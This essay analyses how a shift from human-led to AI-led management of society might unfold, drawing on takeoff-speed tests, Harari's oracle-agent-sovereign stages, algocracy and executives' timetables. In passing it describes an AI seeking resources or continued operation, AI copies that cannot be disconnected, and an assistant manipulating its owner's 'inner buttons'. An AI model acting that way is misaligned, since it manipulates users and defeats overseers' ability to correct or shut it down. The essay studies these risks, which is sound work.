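# From human-led to AI-led management of society: gradual or sudden, and by what stages

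## What AI-led management would mean and how to measure the speed of a transition

Under human-led management of society, people make most of the decisions that shape an economy, a government or a culture, and use machines as aids. In a transition to AI-led management, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would take over most of those decisions in practice, even if people still signed them. No country has AI-led management today, although some governments have handed particular decisions to machines.

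Futurists, historians and AI researchers disagree about whether the transition to AI-led management would be gradual or sudden. Some expect a gradual transition, with enough time between steps for institutions to notice and respond. Others expect a sudden one that finishes before institutions can respond, perhaps because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capability grows rapidly. A gradual transition could still end badly. Some researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and they lose influence without any machine seizing power.

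At the end of 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Many of them work as AI agents, which take a goal, choose the intermediate steps, act, check the result and continue without approval at every stage. Agents are still less dependable on long, open-ended work. No current system is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Developers have only imperfect methods for securing alignment, the degree to which an AI system (or an institution) does what people want.

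### Formal authority and effective control

An AI system's capability does not by itself determine whether it manages a society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a very capable system can work under close supervision, and a poor one can hold broad permissions. A minister who signs every decision an AI system drafts, and never changes one, has formal authority, which is the legal right to decide. But we cannot tell from the signatures alone who has effective control, which is the practical ability to determine or change an outcome.

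The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who may overrule a subordinate but often knows less. The principal becomes informed about the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she chooses the option she prefers. Otherwise she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. The subordinate therefore decides a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If a minister can study one file in twenty, and an AI drafting system finds a workable proposal in 95% of files, the system decides about 90% of them.

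Whether that is bad for the minister depends on α, the fraction of the best attainable benefit that the minister can expect from the subordinate's favourite option. Leaving aside the effort of reading files, the minister in this example gets about 86% of the best possible benefit if α is 0.9 and about 50% if α is 0.5, though the signature on the unread files is the same in both cases.

If the minister approves every draft, the drafts may therefore match what the minister would have chosen, or the minister may be unable to tell whether they do. The useful test is what would happen if a draft were wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a reviewer can catch the error only with good enough information, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and a practical way to change the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly require that reviewers understand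 when to act and have the causal influence to do so, and warn that poorly designed oversight leaves people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Giving the minister explanations or confidence scores may not help much, since *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reports that these have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists more promising checks, such as making reviewers record a judgement before they see the recommendation and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it. An auditor could use these checks to estimate how much effective control the minister has.

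Courts and legislators have faced the same problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to banks, which kept the formal right to grant or refuse a loan. Banks refused applicants with poor scores "in almost all cases", according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, and the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as the automated decision. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A minister who signs everything unread could well fail that standard. For the intelligence services, the Act sets a weaker standard, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The minister has that opportunity, so the same routine would not count as entirely automated. The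 *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Even if the minister lacks effective control, the AI may not have it either. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no ambition of its own and is therefore a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, permitted actions and data. On that view, the minister has lost power to a configuration team. This seems right for many present deployments, and "AI-led" is the wrong label where a handful of people can redirect the system at will. But the argument depends on the system pursuing what its designers configured, which alignment research cannot yet guarantee. Sienicki and Sienicki note that resources or continued operation can help a system pursue almost any objective, though they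 add that this depends on the system and its constraints.

### Capability, adoption and withdrawal

During a transition, AI can become more capable at one speed, spread through institutions at another, and become harder to withdraw at a third.

AI adoption need not closely follow capability, and its pace can vary between regions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their regulation, labour protection and state control differ. Jedlička also criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that reinforces the trend. Opposing feedback, such as strikes and voter opposition, can stall or reverse adoption while the technology keeps improving.

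Withdrawal is the easiest quantity to overlook. Lock-in means that reversing an earlier choice is very difficult or impossible. Drawing on institutional economics, Jedlička attributes it less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and the need to coordinate with others who made the same choice. Any of these can grow at a different rate from AI capability.

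Suppose the share of tax returns that a tax office's software assesses correctly rises steadily from 80% to 90% over five years. During that time, the office keeps forty human assessors who could take the work back within a month. Then it closes their unit in a single budget round. Returning to human assessment would now require recruiting and training forty people, which might take three years. The office has suddenly become much slower to reverse the change, even though the software improved gradually. Conversely, if a much better program arrived overnight and the office kept its assessors, capability would jump but returning to human assessment would be as easy as before.

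### Calendar time, visible steps and time to respond

The simplest measure of speed is calendar time. A "takeoff" here means, roughly, AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

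The length of a transition depends on where one starts and stops measuring. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a report published by the funder Open Philanthropy, focused more on an earlier period, from AI that falls short of humans but already has a huge impact to human-level AI. In 2023 he estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. A change can be continuous and still leave very little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the comparison with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

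One can also measure speed by counting visible steps. A ten-year change that nobody notices until the ninth year may offer fewer chances to correct course than a three-year change with a dozen public milestones. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) proposed judging slowness partly by whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones and whether people are widely alarmed in time, but conceded that such criteria are imprecise. A raw count also treats every step as equal, even though some come too late for anyone to act on them.

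The measure closest to the definitions of gradual and sudden compares the time available with the time institutions need. Sienicki and Sienicki write it as τ_capability < τ_response, which means that consequential changes to deployed systems arrive at shorter intervals than it takes to assess them and put an adequate response in place. The British rules on automated decisions illustrate how long a response can take. Parliament passed the Act in June 2025, and the provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The regulator published draft guidance on 31 March, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and the guidance was still a draft in May, eleven months after the Act passed. AI companies released new leading models several times in those months. The inequality indicates where control might fail but does not prove that it has, because existing restrictions may already cover a new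 system, and a government or company can postpone deployment until it is ready. By this measure, the same three-year transition can be gradual for a fast regulator and sudden for a slow one.

### Christiano's output-doubling test

The best-known numerical test comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. His fuller wording, reproduced by AI Impacts, also covers other intervals, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

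At a constant annual growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Growth of 3% a year, which is fairly ordinary for the world economy, doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Under the test, a takeoff is therefore slow if the world spends some years at growth rates far beyond modern experience before reaching even higher ones. If growth ran at 3%, 10%, 30% and 60% in successive years, output would multiply by about 2.4, and a takeoff in which output doubled again in the fifth year would count as slow because output had already doubled over the previous four. If growth ran at 3%, 5%, 10% and 20% instead, output would multiply by only 1.4, and the same fifth-year doubling would make the takeoff fast.

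Christiano expects the slow version because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and comes earlier. Before AI that can double output in a year, there should be AI that can raise growth to, say, 50% a year, and he thought the gap between them would probably be years. History offers some support for this view. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found candidates only before 3000 BC.

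Even as a measure of technology, the test has a flaw, because a takeoff can count as fast when AI's part of the economy has grown at a constant rate throughout. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth is then about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. A twelve-month doubling begins soon after the second year ends, when output is only about a fifth above its starting level, so the takeoff counts as fast.

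A more basic problem is that economic output doesn't measure who manages society, since the value of what an economy produces is the same whether people or machines chose what to produce. Robots could double production every year under laws that people write and can repeal, while officials could stop making real decisions about benefits, policing or war even if growth stayed at 3%. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to replace ordinary workers but which a political faction could afford as the power behind it. People could lose their influence to this AI years before growth changed, and if growth then rose in stages, the takeoff would still count as slow.

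Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. The parallel is loose because it concerns some people overpowering others, not people delegating to machines. Kokotajlo also says he takes seriously an objection Christiano raised to it. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before any point of no return, because developers could turn AI advances into products much faster than they could with earlier technologies. If he is right about the order, rapid growth would be a useful warning, but one would still have to examine decisions directly to learn who was making them.

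### Legal, practical and physical irreversibility

"Irreversible" covers at least three situations. Legal irreversibility means that nobody has the right to take a decision back. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a contract can give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision, and a treaty or constitutional clause could in principle do the same for an AI system. A state can often legislate its way out of such a commitment, though doing so has drawbacks.

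Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The tax office without assessors faces this practical irreversibility, at least for three years. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures make switching back easier, so practical irreversibility comes in degrees and depends partly on what an institution spends to avoid it.

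A change is physically irreversible if no action anyone could take would restore the earlier state. Death is the clearest case. Another would be an AI system running as many independent copies on machines that nobody can locate or disconnect.

Stronger claims about the loss of human control need stronger evidence. A statute can establish that a right is gone, and a trial withdrawal of AI can show how long a return to human work would take. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain why every realistic way of recovering control would remain blocked. A long period without recovery is not enough, because control could still be recovered later.

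## Harari's three roles for algorithms: oracle, agent and sovereign

People could give up effective control a little at a time to a system that keeps giving them good advice. The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari describes this route in three stages in *Homo Deus* (English edition, 2016). He thinks algorithms may start as oracles, which advise people who then decide. They may then become agents, which pursue a goal that a person has set, and finally sovereigns, which set the goals. He puts no dates on the stages. Authority shifts, he writes, through "a flood of mundane choices" rather than a momentous government decision. Such a transition could take decades and still give institutions very few obvious moments to respond.

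### One journey in three roles

Harari's main example is Waze, a navigation app whose users report traffic jams, accidents and police cars. As an oracle, Waze recommends a route. The driver picks the destination, decides that speed matters more than scenery, and can ignore the app at every junction.

Waze becomes an agent if someone connects it to a self-driving car and asks for the fastest, most scenic or least polluting route home. The passenger still decides the destination and what counts as a good route, but the app chooses the turns without supervision.

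Harari illustrates the sovereign role by supposing that everybody uses Waze. Route 1 is jammed and route 2 is fairly open. If the app shows everyone that route 2 is open, they will all rush there and clog it, so perhaps it shows only half of them. Drivers still choose their destination, but they no longer choose their route knowing the facts.

The change is easier to see in a hypothetical case where 1,000 drivers are heading home. Route 1 takes 30 minutes however many people use it, and route 2 takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. If the app tells everyone about route 2 and they all take it, it also takes 30 minutes and nobody gains. If the app tells only 500, they get home in 20 minutes while the others still take 30. The average falls to 25 minutes, the lowest possible, and nobody is worse off than if the app had told everyone. But the drivers on route 1 asked for the fastest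 route and didn't get it, because the app minimized total travel time, a goal that none of the drivers chose.

This is a milder sovereign than the one Harari describes in the same passage, which manipulates people and shapes their desires. It also isn't clear that the app is the sovereign, because Waze belongs to Google, whose engineers could program it to minimise total travel time or for another goal. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) notes that Waze carries localised advertising and could conceivably favour routes that pass its advertisers. A driver would struggle to tell such a detour from one that relieves traffic.

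### Why people would defer

Harari thinks people learn from experience to defer to algorithms. In a 2017 talk on the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017) page, he describes a driver who wants to turn right at a junction when Google Maps recommends left. Drivers who follow their instincts get stuck in traffic, those who follow the app arrive on time, and next time they trust the app. In the book, the algorithm only has to make fewer mistakes than its user, while in the talk it only has to beat the average human. By the book's standard, people with better-than-average judgement would have good reason to hold out for longer. Harari also expects the advice to improve as databases grow, which would encourage people to delegate more.

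Competition can also push people to delegate. Harari imagines digital assistants, modelled on Microsoft's since-discontinued Cortana, that deal with one another on their owners' behalf. In his scenario, an employer tells applicants not to bother with a CV and has his assistant question theirs instead. Rich people with the newest assistants then have a decisive advantage over poor people with older ones. An applicant might delegate because nobody reads CVs any more, even without believing that the assistant has better judgement. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a similar dilemma, in which people either let AI decide or keep their freedom and forgo significant benefits. It reports that the chief executive of the dating app Bumble was exploring chatbots that would "date each other" to test their users' compatibility, which is very close to something Harari had imagined for Cortana.

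Harari cites a study of Facebook users as evidence that software can judge people well. The 86,220 volunteers filled in a hundred-item personality questionnaire, and an algorithm predicted their answers from the pages and posts they had "liked". The algorithm needed 10 likes to predict the answers better than a volunteer's colleagues, 70 to beat friends, 150 to beat family members and 300 to beat a spouse. On a few matters, such as substance use, it also did better than the volunteers themselves. But for most of the questionnaire the volunteers' own answers were the standard of accuracy, so the comparison couldn't show that the algorithm was more accurate about them than they were. Predicting someone's questionnaire answers also doesn't show that an algorithm can work out which job they should take.

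### Does better advice transfer authority?

Navigation suits Harari's mechanism unusually well because people do it often, find out within the hour whether the advice was good, and mostly agree on what good means. But Harari also imagines Google advising a user who can't decide which of two men to marry. It recommends John over Paul, with an 87% probability that she will be more satisfied with John in the long run. If she marries John, she'll never find out how life with Paul would have gone, so she can't come to trust the advice as a driver does. Statistics on other couples would help only if she accepted somebody's measure of a satisfying marriage.

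People can follow measurably better advice by default and still keep the right to overrule it. Suppose a driver faces 100 junctions, each with a right and a wrong turning. The app picks correctly at 80 and the driver at 70, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree at about 38 junctions, with the app right at 24 and the driver right at 14. If she can't tell which are which, she should follow the app every time. But if she can recognise even a few of the 14, perhaps by seeing that the road ahead is closed, she does better by keeping her veto. Better advice therefore justifies complete deference only when people can't tell good advice from bad. They may lose the ability to tell if they stop practising, and Harari says many people already have no idea where they are once their phone fails.

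Knowing best is also different from having the right to decide. Harari argues that liberal societies gave individuals authority over their own lives because nobody else could know their wishes as well, so the case for that authority collapses once an algorithm can. But this is not the only reason for individual authority. A doctor may know far better than a patient which treatment will work, and still needs the patient's consent. Harari's own medical example supports this distinction. The actress Angelina Jolie had a double mastectomy after a genetic test found a mutation that carries an 87% probability of breast cancer, and Harari accepts that another woman with the same result might well have refused the operation.

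In passages reproduced in Nat Eliason's notes on *Homo Deus*, Harari describes Dataism as an emerging creed that values everything by its contribution to data processing. Someone who believes this has an obvious reason to let the best data processor decide. Harari does not fully endorse the creed. He doubts that life "boils down to mere decision-making", and he ends the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms. He told the Carnegie Council audience that his scenarios were possibilities, not forecasts, and pointed out that North and South Korea had made very different choices about electricity.

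### The resolution and the pizza

Harari points out that an assistant such as Cortana may face conflicting wishes from the same person. In his example, a user makes a New Year's resolution to diet and go to the gym every day. A week later, when it's time for the gym, the user asks Cortana to turn on the TV and order pizza. Harari attributes the resolution to the "narrating self", which makes plans and tells the story of a life, and the request to the "experiencing self", which lives in the moment. He asks which self Cortana should obey, and leaves the question open.

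If the assistant orders the pizza, it follows the user's latest wish. If it refuses, it enforces an earlier wish over the current one, and it needs a rule for when resolutions outrank requests. The user could supply the rule in January by asking for no pizza on gym days, but someone still has to decide whether the user can cancel it when hungry. The assistant could instead mention the gym and ask whether the user still wants the pizza, which leaves the decision with the user if the wording is neutral. Harari doubts that it would be. Anyone can silence an alarm clock by pressing a button, he writes, whereas Cortana would have learned which "inner buttons" to push to get its owner to follow its advice.

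The pizza example supports the idea of a slide from agent to sovereign better than the traffic jam does. An instruction to serve the user doesn't specify which of the user's wishes to serve, so even a perfectly obedient assistant has to rank them. Its manufacturer would probably set that ranking through the default settings, and a manufacturer that earned commission on pizza might not be neutral.

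### From agent to sovereign

Harari says only that oracles "may well evolve into agents and finally into sovereigns", and an agent need not become a sovereign. A passenger can let the car choose the turns without letting it choose the destination. In the Waze example, the app becomes sovereign because everybody trusts the same oracle, without first becoming an agent that drives the cars. In a city with several competing apps, or with many drivers who ignore their advice, an app might never become sovereign.

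The writer Calum Chace raises a different doubt in *Week Three*, an instalment of his review of the book. He is "un-persuaded" that data could become sovereign, however much there is or however complex it gets. He thinks Harari would have done better to write about consciousness, with human minds merging into one. This objection weakens the grander claims of Dataism, in which a cosmic data-processing system eventually absorbs humanity. It matters less for the everyday version, because software doesn't need to be conscious to determine who gets a loan. But Chace has found a real gap in the argument, since more data doesn't explain where a system would get goals of its own.

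Harari's later account partly fills the gap by changing what "agent" means. In an interview with the podcaster Rich Roll, transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that a coffee machine would really be an AI if it invented a new drink and made you a cup without being asked. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, he contrasts AI, which can start to decide for itself what to print, with the printing press, whose owners always made that decision. An agent in this sense already does some of what *Homo Deus* reserved for the sovereign, so the middle stage of the old sequence has mostly gone.

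Harari's evidence is social media. Companies set their algorithms to increase the time people spent on the platforms, and the algorithms learned to do this by provoking hatred, fear and greed, which worked best, though nobody had asked for that. He treats the resulting harm to democracy as a fact but doesn't quantify it in the interview. Even if he is right, the companies could still have changed the objective, so the episode is better evidence that people failed to use their control than that they lost it.

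In the *Nexus* version, too, AI can gain power without a robot rebellion. Harari compares AI to a brilliant tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system because she knows how to use it. Banks, universities and armies are installing AI in existing systems that offer similar power. He expects "AI bureaucrats" to give the orders, even in wars where people pull the trigger.

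It can be hard to tell whether algorithms already act as sovereigns. Harari spent months trying to find out how Israel used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and heard two incompatible accounts. In one, people with little time or willingness to check bombed what the system selected. In the other, the system flagged buildings that analysts then investigated thoroughly. He suspects that practice varied during the war. If so, the same software was close to an oracle in some months and close to a sovereign in others, depending on how carefully people checked its output.

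Harari is pessimistic about reversing a shift to AI management. When Noema asked him about companies that promise to pull the plug if AI gets out of hand, he replied that this could work for a small malfunction but that nobody can shut down all the world's militaries, hospitals and schools. His objection is practical, and he is probably right about switching everything off at once. A government could still withdraw AI from one institution at a time, or keep the system and change its objective. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) records him again describing AI as an agent at Davos in January 2026. According to ForkLog, he also warned leaders there that in ten years they would no longer be able to decide whether AIs should act as autonomous agents. The ten years apply only to that decision, and the takeover itself could take much longer.

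### Algocracy and unexplained decisions

Chace calls Harari's end state "extreme algocracy". The philosopher John Danaher discusses the ordinary kind in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses the word for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and constrain what people can do. He doesn't intend it as an insult, and it doesn't require a machine to seize power. A tax office would qualify if its software picked people to audit only when an official asked, or if the software issued court summonses continuously and officials only chose whether to act on them.

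Harari is mostly concerned with whether people will defer to better decisions, while Danaher asks whether such decisions would be legitimate. Danaher starts from an argument for rule by experts that the philosopher David Estlund examined. If we should judge public decisions by their outcomes, and some people know better than others how to reach good ones, then decisions would seem to be more legitimate if those people made them. Replacing the experts with algorithms gives a political version of Harari's argument from superior advice. Danaher resists the conclusion because he thinks good outcomes are only part of what makes a decision legitimate. People must also be able to understand and take part in the procedures that bind them, and growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

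Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The system is apparently very efficient, and the workers understand its purpose, but none of them could find anything without it. Danaher worries that public administration could go the same way through a series of sensible purchases, and writes that the threat "can sneak up on us". Harari gave the Carnegie Council audience an example from banking, in which a customer asks why he was refused a loan and the bank replies that it doesn't know, but that the algorithm tends to be right.

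Danaher argues that a state that coerces people owes them a chance to examine the factors it uses, though not every technical detail. Telling taxpayers only that the software looks for likely evaders is not enough, in his view. He sees several obstacles to this scrutiny, including trade secrets, machine-learning systems that even their programmers can't interpret, and interacting layers of software. If a few programmers do understand the system, citizens are again ruled by experts.

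Danaher doesn't recommend removing the systems. Understaffed tax agencies catch more evasion with them, and a well-designed algorithm might be less biased than an official, although it can also copy the official's bias. He doubts that any single remedy, such as requiring human review, would be enough, but accepts that a combination might be.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's case is too simple. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading to other wrongs, when rulers violate the public's rights or fail in their obligations to it. Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so critics of algocracy need a new argument. That may be true of a system that governs alone, but the bank in the loan example and the officials in the tax example still have their obligations when they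 use software. If they can't explain a decision, the customer or taxpayer could hold them to account for it.

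## Two optimistic timetables: Graylin and Rosenberg's three phases and Altman's gentle singularity

Harari put no dates on the passage from oracle to sovereign, but some technology executives have dated similar transitions, which they expect to go well. In *Our Next Reality* (2024), Alvin Wang Graylin, then an executive at the headset maker HTC, and Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, describe a sequence of three phases lasting more than fifty years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 essay that he expects changes at least as large within about ten years. Graylin, Rosenberg and Altman all assume that people will have time to adjust.

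### Graylin's tool, patron and children

*Our Next Reality* is a debate between Graylin and Rosenberg, and the three phases are Graylin's. *The 3 phases of AI evolution that could play out this century* (Graylin, 2024), an extract from the book, describes AI as a tool for the first ten years, a patron for the next forty, and humanity's children after that. If the first phase began at publication, the tool phase would end in 2034 and the patron phase in 2074. Graylin calls the dates estimates and is more confident about the order.

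While AI is a tool, people make the decisions and use AI to work more efficiently. Graylin doesn't say who pays, but presumably companies and consumers buy AI as they buy other software. To reach the next phase, AI would have to do so much work that many people no longer needed a job, and somebody would have to replace their wages. In the Voices of VR interview *“Our Next Reality” Book Debates Future of XR + AI*, Graylin expected AI to very quickly displace 10 to 40% of the population, or maybe more.

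Companies may stop treating AI as just a tool well before that. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) reports a study he co-wrote of 51 successful corporate AI projects. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents worked alone and referred only some cases to a person, and 30% where a person had to approve what the agents did. The approvals may not have caused the difference, since companies may require them for harder or riskier work. But a manager who saw those figures would be tempted to stop requiring approval.

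In the patron phase, AI supports people while they pursue art, science or whatever else they choose, much of it in virtual worlds. Graylin doesn't say who decides how much support each person gets. This is a large omission because a patron can usually attach conditions to support or withdraw it.

In the interview, Graylin said governments should provide a safety net. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) points out that today's safety nets get most of their funding from employment. Suppose 100 workers each pay $10 a day to support 25 people at $40 a day each. If AI takes the jobs of 40 workers, the top of Graylin's range, the other 60 must support 65 people, and each would have to pay about $43 a day.

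Graylin has more recently proposed taxing automation. Governments could add a surcharge to commercial AI use, tax data centres more heavily than other buildings, or charge companies that use AI to cut many jobs. The money would pay for retraining and a basic income. Graylin thinks the taxes would probably also slow deployment, giving the economy more time to adapt. His argument for them comes from an economic model by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. In the model, when a company replaces its workers, they spend less everywhere, but in a market of *N* companies it bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales. Each company therefore automates more than is good for the companies as a group.

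Falling prices could make it cheaper to support people without wages. Graylin argues that if AI let bakeries make ten times as much bread, competition would push the price of a $4 loaf towards $0.40. He expects prices to fall much less for nursing, childcare and other services that are hard to automate, which people without wages would still need. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals for sharing income once artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, has taken many jobs. They deliberately leave out how the state would raise the money.

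### One superintelligence and 200 nations

Graylin expects the world's separate AGI systems to merge, after fifty years "if not sooner", into a single superintelligence. He thinks it would be wise enough to unite about 200 nations and would "help us manage a peaceful planet" where everyone is provided for. He calls such systems our children because they would inherit human culture, and he hopes they will treat us as honoured ancestors.

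It isn't clear who would make the decisions. "Help us manage" suggests that people would, but in the interview Graylin compared the system to Plato's philosopher king and said he would sooner trust an AI leader than either of the main candidates in that year's American presidential election. He also offered a much weaker version in which AI is only an oracle, as in Harari's first stage, that warns leaders against, for example, raising interest rates or breaking off trade. Nobody would pay in the ordinary sense, since the superintelligence would presumably direct most production, and Graylin hopes only that it "pays for our retirement home".

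The book's fifty years are hard to reconcile with Graylin's other forecasts, which suggest a much more sudden transition. In the interview he thought AGI fairly likely by 2030, and he expected it to become superintelligent so fast that people would not have years to manage the change. If so, superintelligence would arrive while AI was still supposed to be a tool, and people would have to spend the remaining decades handing over authority. By 2026 he was also warning that economic disruption could unfold in five to ten years, compared with 40 to 80 for earlier industrial revolutions, and that society was not set up for such a shock.

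Graylin attaches two conditions: developers must find a lasting solution to alignment, and bad actors must not misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, he writes, the future "could be quite dark". He worries much more about bad actors than about a hostile superintelligence, because he expects very intelligent beings to be compassionate. He notes that an adult playing a board game with children doesn't try to crush them, and he cites a 2022 paper that found links between intelligence and compassion. But adults go easy on children largely because they already care about them. In the interview, Graylin himself made a much colder comparison, saying that a superintelligence would regard us roughly as he regards an ant crossing his table, whose opinions don't interest him.

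The timetable has no account of how nations would consent. Somebody would have to ask 200 governments to accept a common manager, and decide what to do about those that refused or later changed their minds. If each government had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 agreed would be only about 13%. Real governments would influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher, but some might then agree only because powerful neighbours had. In the interview, Graylin proposed an international project, modelled on the Apollo programme, to build one AGI and share it with everyone. He has since explored an alternative to rivalry between the United States and China, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Alvin W. Graylin* page. An agreement between those two countries would be very important, but it would leave out most of the people to be governed.

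Rosenberg rejects his co-author's ending. He calls it wishful thinking to believe that people could control a self-aware superintelligence or count on its kindness, and he thinks Graylin has projected human feelings onto a machine. He suggests that a superintelligence might remove the atmosphere because its solar panels would work better without it. He wants governments to contain the technology as they contain nuclear weapons. He also studies "swarm" systems, in which AI links groups of people so that they make better decisions together than any of them would alone.

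Graylin replied that even a million chess masters would lose to the best chess program. This is a strong point about skill but less persuasive about government, because chess players agree that the aim is checkmate, while much of politics is disagreement about aims. A swarm might still have a better claim than an AI to choose those aims, even if it chose worse policies.

### Altman's smooth curve

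The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) describes a less dramatic change that has already begun. Altman wrote that 2025 had brought agents that can do real cognitive work, that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

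Altman thinks this will feel manageable because people get used to things. They soon go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine", he writes, and then people expect them. He adds that exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve.

Altman is right about the shape of the curve. If a capability doubles every year, then in any year it is 32 times as great as it was five years earlier and a thirty-second as great as it will be five years later. But we can't tell from the shape whether we are safe, because a capability that doubled every week would follow the same curve on a chart covering a shorter period.

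Smooth growth in AI capability can also outpace institutions. Suppose a capability doubles every year and a legislature needs four years to draft a law, pass it and bring it into force. The capability grows 2⁴ = 16 times in that time. If AI could complete one-hour tasks when drafting began, it could complete 16-hour tasks when the law took effect. If the law required a person to check every finished task, and was written with one-hour tasks in mind, a reviewer would have to check two working days of work at once.

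In general, the change is 2^(*T*/*d*), where *T* is the response time and *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of one year, a legislature that acted in two years would face a fourfold change. If the doubling time fell to six months and the law still took four years, the change would be 256-fold. Altman gives a reason to expect shorter doubling times, since he thinks AI might one day do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, capability would grow 256-fold in about 43 months, before the four-year law was in force.

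Other arguments for a gentle transition are better than the shape of the curve. A law that let officials reverse any decision about benefits would make sense no matter how good the software became. Organisations also take time to change. In the study Graylin co-wrote, some companies transformed their work with AI in weeks, while others took years with the same technology.

Altman's own dates make the mismatch worse. He doubts that society will adopt a new social contract all at once, but expects gradual changes to add up to something big over "a few decades". Yet he also imagines that by 2035 people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Individuals may well get used to that pace, but a pension system would be harder to adapt.

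### Altman's milestones at the end of 2026

The milestone for 2025 has held up. Even Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), who have no reason to favor OpenAI, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that in 2025 coding agents became able to automate software tasks lasting hours.

Altman's prediction for 2026 came true more clearly than his cautious wording required. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof in a form that a computer can check. Both results are novel insights. But mathematics is a favourable case for AI, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Nobody can check a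 tax system or a peace treaty in the same way, so the results are weaker evidence about whether AI would govern well.

The robot milestone isn't due until 2027, and its wording is loose enough that ordinary factory robots might already meet it. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robot installations, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Altman more ambitiously suggests that people might build the first million humanoid robots, which would then run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, and build more robots. No humanoid robots do this at the end of 2026. Graylin's patron phase depends on robots much more than AI-led management does, because most people can't stop working until robots do the physical work, whereas an AI system could run a ministry while people still drove the trucks.

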